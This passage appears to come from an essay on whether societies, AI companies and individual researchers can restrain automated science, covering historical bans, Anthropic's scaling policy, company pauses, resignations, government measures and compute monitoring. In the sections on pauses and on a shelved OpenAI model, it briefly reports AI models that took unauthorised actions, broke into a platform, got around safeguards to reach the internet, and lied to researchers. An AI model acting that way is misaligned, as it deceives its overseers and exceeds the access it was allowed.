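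This doubt is only partly justified, because cheaper electricity would have benefited the companies that sold it, and governments are supposed to care about gains that are spread across the population. Still, the cases are a better guide to some sciences than to others. A medical discovery, like cleaner air, mostly benefits people other than those who produce it. But an AI company that improves its own research keeps much of the gain, at least for a while, and none of the three studies concerns an incentive like that.

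### Weapons, cloning, printing and codes

States have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it. A 1995 United Nations protocol forbids lasers designed to blind people. The Red Cross said this was the first such ban on a weapon of military interest since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Sandberg reports that interest in blinding lasers appears low, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep was born, and he thinks these bans worked simply because very few people wanted cloning.

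Biological weapons are a less clear case, because the treaty against them has no means of enforcement and the Soviet Union worked on them in secret. Sandberg still thinks that the taboo and general political agreement have slowed their spread. Governments could restrict the materials and key components for nuclear weapons, but he thinks political pressure on states has mattered more than law. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that between 31 and 38 states seriously considered nuclear weapons programmes and that most abandoned them.

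Barnett and colleagues also give examples of restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control printing with licences and censorship, but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but anyone could copy the code, and it spread over the Internet.

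In all three failures, the authorities wanted to control a technology that they or their own people went on using. Kings licensed printers, British mills ran on the machines, and the American government encrypted its own messages. Everyone else could see how useful it was and had a reason to get it. These cases are better evidence about one country automating its research and trying to keep others from doing the same than about an agreement under which everyone held back.

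Some famous examples of restraint are also doubtful. Sandberg notes that there is little evidence of a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, which is often said to have lasted about three centuries, and that Europeans may have exaggerated the ban to explain why the empire seemed backward.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget technologies that nobody built. The hydrogen bomb is far better known than the 10-gigaton bomb planned by Edward Teller, who helped invent it. Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build machines that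 think and put the money into more practical computing.

Maas adds that hindsight distorts the cases people do remember. When a state gives up a technology, historians may assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to get it if it had. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases Maas finds that leaders worried about risks, treaties or public opinion, or that officials were fighting among themselves.

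His collection also includes centuries-long delays that nobody intended. Weavers had worked for about five thousand years before someone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The sawmill example shows that a belief about what is possible can delay a technology as well as speed it up.

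Maas has shown that restraint happens, but not how often, because he went looking for examples and nobody has a list of all the technologies that people might have held back. His cases also differ in kind, and some may not be restraint at all. If nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, then nobody was resisting it, and nuclear-powered aircraft failed partly because they cost too much. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* distinguishes motives more carefully, separating technologies that people gave up out of concern for others from other failures to pursue something valuable. It also lists eleven other plausible cases of giving up a technology out of concern for others, including airships and fracking, that it had not yet investigated.

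### Whether restraint works only when it is cheap

Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint works only where a technology has a close substitute or its gains are slow. If they are right, cases of successful restraint don't refute their position. The cases where control failed mostly fit this claim. For example, a merchant in 1995 who wanted to take card payments over the Internet had no good alternative to encryption. The table shows whether the cases where people held back fit it too.

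| Technology | Close substitute? | Quick, large gain for whoever adopts it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes, coal and gas | Moderate | Some countries refused, others built |
| Geoengineering | No, cutting emissions costs far more | No, everyone shares the cooling | No large-scale use |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 | Partly, ordinary trials | Perhaps billions of dollars | Delay |
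| Human cloning | Yes, other ways to have children | No | Bans in most countries |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, other weapons | Small | Ban has largely held |
| Biological weapons | Yes, for states with nuclear weapons | Uncertain | Ban, with secret violations |
| Nuclear weapons | Sometimes, an ally's protection | Yes | Most programmes ended, nine states armed |

Nuclear power fits the objection best, though cloning and blinding lasers fit it too. Americans might save $16 billion a year from nuclear power, but that is about 4% of the $400 billion they spend on electricity, so they could afford to forgo the savings.

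Geoengineering doesn't fit so well. The only other way to prevent the damage is to cut emissions much faster, which would cost far more. Barnett and colleagues could reply that most of the benefit lies decades ahead. But a simpler explanation is that a country that does nothing still gets the cooling if another country pays for it. No one falls behind by waiting, so there is little competitive pressure to start. Automated science may be like this where researchers publish their results, because a country could keep its own scientists and still use discoveries that machines made elsewhere.

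Challenge trials would be the strongest counterexample if they could have saved two months, because saving that much time in a pandemic is a quick and enormous gain. Doubt about how long they would have taken to prepare makes the case much weaker.

More states gave up their nuclear weapons programmes than ended up with a bomb, although Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main example of failed restraint. Some that gave them up could rely on an ally's weapons as a kind of substitute, but they still went without a weapon that has no equal. However, the United States, Russia and China all have nuclear weapons, and only a few powerful states need to pursue automated science for it to happen.

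None of these cases shows all the great powers giving up a technology that had no substitute and offered each of them a quick, large gain that it could keep. For AI research, the coordination premise is therefore hard to refute from history. In most other sciences, machines alone compete with machines assisted by a few scientists. If the scientists add only a few per cent to the cost, the closest precedent is nuclear power, which many countries did without at about the same extra cost.

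### Refusal or delay

Barnett and colleagues also say that restraint only delays a technology, and recent events partly support them.

Geoengineering is becoming respectable. Over 250 people attended a summit on it in Reykjavik in October 2026 (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026), only a few years after hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding of the field. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). It appears to have run some outdoor experiments, though SRM360 could find no details of where or when (*Stardust*). A British government agency is paying for a balloon flight that will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring it all back (SRM360, *Natural Materials for Stratospheric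 Aerosol Injection*). Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, the motive that was missing before.

Opposition has grown as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* counts 70 bills to ban or restrict such work in 29 American states in the latest legislative session. Only one became law, but Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida now have bans. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the start-up Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", had enough cash for 13 months. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) observes that the world still hasn't decided whether to use the technology, more than fifty years after scientists first proposed the idea.

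According to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, only the United States and China could carry out geoengineering on a large scale if other countries objected. Having only two such countries makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but either one could end the restraint by itself.

American restraint on nuclear power lasted more than forty years but has begun to weaken, in large part because rich technology companies want electricity for their AI data centres. Jamison (2026), in *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, describes some of the largest as "suddenly embracing nuclear power". The government is speeding up approvals, though AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* points out that a plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop. The old obstacles also remain. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won’t Save the AI Buildout* notes that the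 country still has no permanent store for its most radioactive waste, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may refuse plants that leave them with all the risks.

Of the seven technologies in the table, most of the world seems to have refused only cloning and blinding lasers, which hardly anyone wanted. Some countries refused nuclear power or nuclear weapons, while others went ahead. States have secretly broken the ban on biological weapons, challenge trials came late, and geoengineering could still be either refused or adopted. Embryo editing shows how one person can break a widely held rule. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos without state oversight, and children were born with edited genes.

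How much such breaches matter depends on what the restraint is for. AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. A restraint meant to keep people in science can tolerate more breaches. Italy did without reactors while France built dozens, and a university could likewise keep its chemists even if a company somewhere did chemistry without any.

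### Sandberg's conditions for a ban

Sandberg compared successful and unsuccessful bans and found three conditions that help a ban succeed: the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or has an obvious use; few people want it; and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Encryption in the 1990s met none of these conditions. A nuclear power station, by contrast, is impossible to hide, and in most countries one regulator can stop it.

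Automated science scores differently depending on whether it uses frontier models (the most advanced ones, which companies run in their own data centres) or models anyone can download.

| Condition | Frontier systems | Freely available models |
|---|---|---|
| Large, visible infrastructure | Mostly met, since data centres are hard to hide | Not met, since anyone can copy the files |
| Little demand | Not met | Not met |
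| Single point of decision | Partly met, since a few companies in a few countries build them | Not met after release |

The first score is too high even for frontier systems. Inspectors can find a data centre, but according to AI Impacts they may not be able to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine. It would be even harder to tell whether a scientist at the company is directing the research or approving everything without reading it. Freely available models also start out in a data centre, so they can be controlled when the developer decides whether to release them, but not afterwards.

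Automated science most clearly fails the condition of low demand, though this depends on the kind of automation. Almost every laboratory wants agents that do the dull work. Far fewer may want to replace their last scientist, because doing so would save them little. A rule against only strong automation, which leaves no scientists, would therefore meet less resistance than a ban on AI in research, but compliance would be much harder to check.

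AI Impacts and Maas give further reasons for pessimism. The taboo on geoengineering worked because the field had hardly begun, whereas thousands of people have already built careers on AI. Maas adds that states have found it easier to give up projects that would yield nothing for many years. AI companies, by contrast, sell each improvement as they make it.

More encouragingly, Sandberg finds that bans affect research more than the technology itself, because most researchers work openly, obey the law and want funding and prestige. In 1996, Congress banned federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. This kept much of the government's money out of stem cell research, but private donors and several states paid for the work instead. Similarly, a public funder that required humans to direct research could probably get most universities to comply, while companies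 with their own money carried on automating.

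## What one company or researcher can achieve by declining

An AI company may choose to hold back even when no funder can make it do so. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. This is the clearest test so far of whether an AI company can commit to holding back while its rivals carry on.

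### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. The last version to include it, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptably low. As its models became more capable, it would have to introduce stricter safeguards or stop, whatever other companies did. But Anthropic had deliberately left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined, so nobody could tell how much the company would have to give up to keep the promise.

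Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research.

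Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the American government had begun to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, some safeguards may be more than any one company can provide. The research institute RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

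In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These commitments resemble good play in an assurance game, but neither covers a close race against a careless rival, when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

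In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2.

The appendix matters for automated science because "highly capable" refers to automated research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major cause. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet it. Even if a model clearly qualified,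 the appendix would probably not require a pause, since Anthropic's rivals are only a few months behind and it would be hard to show that all of them have the risks under control.

### Whether competition forced the change

Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals is what the competition premise predicts. But the company also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise when keeping it was not yet too burdensome. It had introduced the safeguards it needed up to then without excessive difficulty. Even a company with no rivals would have faced unclear tests and hackers it could not stop. And a company that simply wanted to keep growing would have had good reason to blame competition.

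The case shows that rivals can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them. We can't tell what Anthropic would have lost by keeping the promise, because it never had to act on it.

One argument against declining is that a careful company does more good by staying in the race. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of getting there first, staying in gives an overall chance of 66% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60%), compared with 60% if it stops.

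But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company pushes others to go faster as well as to behave better. In the same example, if Anthropic's participation lowered everyone's chance of success by more than six percentage points, the world would be better off without it. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect.

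Anthropic can point to some good influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks. But publishing a framework is much less demanding than stopping work, and so far there is better evidence that companies will copy a framework than that they will follow another company in stopping.

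### Weeks of delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to make the model safer and harder to steal. Its policy didn't require the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.

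Earlier pauses followed incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI delayed training again in September, when a model got around its safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

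Neither company seems to have lost its place among the leaders because of these pauses. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. When companies are a few months apart, each can probably lose several weeks without falling behind. But several weeks is much less than a year, and the other companies don't have to wait. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's progress.

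Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a delay has really slowed a company down. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

One of Anthropic's measures applies directly to automated research. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. If such a model appeared every six months, the wait would take up about 8% of the time between models. It would slow progress by less than that, because researchers could go on using the previous model.

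In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, which would be a strong form of automated AI research. But he doesn't ask for science in general to stay in human hands, and he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

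OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra may have been restraint, since it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which customers pay for. But the decision could also have served its commercial interests, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them. A carmaker that cares only about profit will still fix faulty brakes before selling a car. OpenAI had also released three other models that month, so it had plenty to sell in the meantime.

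The decision therefore looks more like quality control than restraint, although OpenAI's standard may have been stricter than its customers would have demanded. A company would show restraint more clearly if it withheld a model that worked well, that customers wanted and that rivals had already matched, because the model could harm other people. Even then, the company could still use the model to automate its own research.

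### One contributor among 5,000

Some employees have decided that their companies aren't careful enough. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years as a researcher, giving up his equity, and warned that AI could cause human extinction. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

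People asked not to help automate research often answer, "if I don't do it, someone else will". Suppose 5,000 people contribute equally to a three-year project to automate research. If one of them leaves at the start and nobody replaces her, each of the others has to do 1/4,999 more work, which delays the project by about five hours. If the company replaces her with someone 90% as productive, the delay is about half an hour. If she joins a rival with the same goal, her departure may not delay the automation of research at all.

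As AI takes over more of the work, each person's departure matters even less. If agents did half of this project, losing her would delay it by only about two and a half hours. People who want to slow automated research by withholding their labour therefore have more power now than they will later.

But contributors aren't all equal, and a departure can have other effects.

| What happens | Average delay |
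|---|---|
| One ordinary contributor leaves, with no replacement | 5 hours |
| A replacement does 90% as much | 30 minutes |
| Someone irreplaceable who does 2% of the work leaves | 22 days |
| Nine other ordinary contributors follow the first | 2 days |
| The departure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a one-year delay | 9 hours, plus the direct effect |

The 22-day figure applies if the others can do her share but work no faster than usual. If nobody else understands her part, the project might stop until someone does. But if the project is mainly short of computing power, her absence may hardly slow it.

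One resignation can have a larger effect if others imitate it. If each person who leaves persuades an average of 0.5 others, one resignation leads to a total of two, counting the first. If the average is 0.9, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. If the average reaches 1, people keep leaving until hardly anyone willing to leave remains.

The effect of public attention is harder to measure. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. In November Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. Less than two weeks later the company announced its delay, but the summer's security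 incidents had already put it under pressure, so we can't tell how much his resignation contributed. A warning about how powerful AI is could also attract investors.

Employees can have influence without leaving. In July, staff at several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the expected explosion in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Two months after the petition, Amodei called his first essay on the subject *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The staff had already made the phrase familiar, though he may have had his own reasons.

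Applicants can influence companies too. Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates may praise a practice only because they want the job. Still, a person who turns down a job can achieve more by explaining why than by declining quietly, because the company can respond only to reasons it has heard.

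### Inevitability as an excuse

Drago thinks that believing automated science is inevitable can give the people who build it an excuse not to feel responsible for it. But even if the belief is true, it gives them no reason to take part. If one person's work makes no difference, the world loses nothing when she does something else, so she needs another reason to stay, such as her salary.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits arriving in a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has clearly taken someone's lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice what any single bandit took, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover thought we should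 hold each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

Delaying a project by even five hours can be one of the most important things a person ever does, though the effect is tiny as a share of the project. If the project would cure a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, about 300 more people would die because of the delay, and if it would do equal harm, the delay would prevent about as many deaths.

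Glover's reasoning doesn't fully answer someone whose replacement would do exactly the same work. Derek Parfit comes closer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes nobody worse off. A company can replace one of its 5,000 contributors within weeks, but it could hardly replace all of them at once, so together they could stop the project.

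Parfit's principle supports leaving only if the project is harmful overall. Barnett and colleagues expect enormous benefits from full automation, and if they are right, the 5,000 contributors are jointly doing something good. The principle also doesn't show that one person's leaving would help, so a contributor who can't persuade anyone to leave with her may still do more good by staying.

### Doing good from inside

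Bernard Williams described such a choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought it mattered morally what George himself did, not only how much weapons research took place. Someone who cares only about the results would probably think George should take the job and work slowly.

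A careful researcher at an AI company can make a similar case for staying. If she leaves, her replacement may be less likely to report a dangerous fault, and if all the careful people leave, there may be nobody left to argue for a delay. Hubinger agreed with Coxon while working on the problem at Anthropic, and staying and leaving are both reasonable responses to the same fear.

But the case for staying depends on what she can do that her replacement wouldn't. She may do a great deal of good if she can delay an unsafe release, but she may do more harm than she prevents if she spends most of her time making models more capable and nobody acts on her warnings. She may also keep finding reasons to stay. She could decide in advance what would make her leave, but she can revise her own rule even more easily than Anthropic revised its policy. Telling colleagues the rule would at least make it embarrassing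 to change.

Most scientists don't work for AI companies, and for them the argument that someone else will automate science if they don't is often weaker. If a chemistry professor refuses to let agents replace her students, other laboratories may automate anyway, but her students still learn chemistry, and nobody else would necessarily have trained them. She can help ensure that some people can still check automated science, even though she can't stop it by herself.

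## What laws, agreements and alternative tools can achieve

A government can require every university it funds to keep teaching students to do chemistry, while a professor can do this only for her own students. Whether such a rule works depends on what it restricts, whether anyone can check that people obey it, and whether someone beyond its reach can take the gains that others give up. Most of the measures that politicians and AI companies have proposed would restrict computing power, the release of powerful models, or AI that improves AI, and very few would stop a laboratory from replacing its scientists with AI.

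### Banning superintelligence or self-improvement

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

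This bill is both too narrow and too broad for someone who wants people to keep their place in science. A machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to replace a chemist, and one that could only do chemistry might have none of the forbidden traits. A pause on all advanced AI would also delay tools that scientists would welcome.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement means AI that builds better AI, so this ban would cover the field where companies have the strongest incentive to remove people, without restricting the rest of science. The ban would be hard to define. If it covered any use of AI in AI research, it would outlaw the coding tools that these companies' engineers use all day. A ban on only fully autonomous work would have had no effect at Anthropic in August, when Claude led about 26%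 of the company's research and development but did none of it at the level that counts as autonomous.

Congress could choose something in between, such as requiring a person to approve each training run for a new model. Inspectors could check that someone had signed, but they couldn't tell from the signature whether that person understood what they were approving. A company in another country could train models without this approval and keep the better AI that resulted. The United States could slow that company down by blocking chip sales to it, but couldn't force it to employ people.

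### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government has shown that it can take a finished model away from a company's customers. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers got them back on July 1.

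Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told his staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information.

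This episode is evidence that a government can restrain a leading AI company. The Commerce Department needed no new law, and Anthropic complied even though its rivals could go on selling their models. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks, and officials were worried about cyberattacks, not about scientists losing their work. There is also no sign that the government stopped Anthropic from training its next models.

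The government suffered as well, because the red teams of the National Security Agency (NSA), which test systems by attacking them, lost access to Mythos in June. Defense One (2026) reported that their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, an early-access programme that Anthropic had extended to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Withholding one company's model also achieves less as others catch up. By August, Defense One reported, OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar capabilities.

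Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement. Much of this system is secret. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA sometimes slowed models before their release. Secret rules can restrain American companies, but they can't reassure China. If the two countries are in an assurance game, each needs to see that the other is holding back.

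### Promises between companies and countries

AI company employees have asked for a way to show when a company is holding back. More than 1,200 of them signed the July petition "Pacing the Frontier" within about a day of its publication. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The petition asks for help building the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

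Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later rather than to pause now. Other experts said that the companies needed a neutral party to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Such a party would be enough for companies that would hold back if they trusted one another, but those that would rather cheat even when their rivals comply would also need to face penalties.

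On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

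Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

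The Paris signatories gave up so little that outsiders gain almost nothing by staying out. A UN agreement could in principle cover every country, but Guterres has so far proposed only a deadline for one, not its terms. The accord is more useful, because auditors already familiar with a company's records could later check whether it was obeying a limit. None of these promises would require a company to keep human scientists in its laboratories, and it could pass every safety test with a model that does all its research alone.

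### Counting computing power

A limit on AI has to apply to something inspectors can measure, usually computing power. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed hard limits on how much computation anyone may use to train a neural network and on how fast the network may run. Countries would set the limits nationally and internationally, and security features in the hardware would verify compliance. Aguirre thought people could get nearly all the benefits they really wanted from AI within these limits.

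A regulator could monitor AI training through the advanced chips it requires. Few companies can make these chips, so the regulator could record who buys them and where they go. Inspectors could then visit the data centres that house them, which they can find from their electricity use and cooling equipment. Each chip could keep a secure count of the operations it performed, and the owner would report the total for each training run. Chips could also be built to stop working unless the regulator renewed their licences.

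Training an AI model is easier to detect than running one because it takes far more chips. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ operations. A chip common at the time could do about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about 39 days and need as much electricity as several thousand homes. About 128 of the same chips could run the finished model at a good speed, but they would have needed more than eight years to train it. A regulator that found every large data centre could still miss a laboratory running a copied model on so few chips.

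A limit on training computation also weakens as methods improve. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100 times the legal limit today, and researchers cut the computation needed by two thirds every year. After a little over four years, anyone could train it legally. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean banning training runs that were legal the year before. Developers can also save a great deal of computation by starting from an existing model, as Aguirre notes. If they spread the training over many small sites, inspectors would have to recognize that the pieces belonged to one training run and add them up.

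Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether people or machines were doing the research, because a laboratory where scientists choose the questions could use as many chips as a fully automated one. Monitoring computing power could slow automated science or limit its scale, but enforcing a rule to keep people in research would require another kind of evidence.

### The dispute over code-breaking research

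Cryptography gave governments a reason to hold back one line of automated research but not the rest. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime factors of a number. Post-quantum encryption relies on different problems, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their AI was making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reported that they hadn't broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that in mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using the company's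 AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The next day the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

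Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded with a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses didn't affect the American government's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies didn't announce a pause, but they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had previously intended.

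On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so it is still unclear what the agency asked for and whether anyone paused. The best-documented restrictions are the ones the companies put on themselves.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports caution about publishing discoveries and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she thinks that slowing this research would be a mistake (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a code because experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. If honest researchers stop, their adversaries may find the same weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,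 so she has a commercial interest in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

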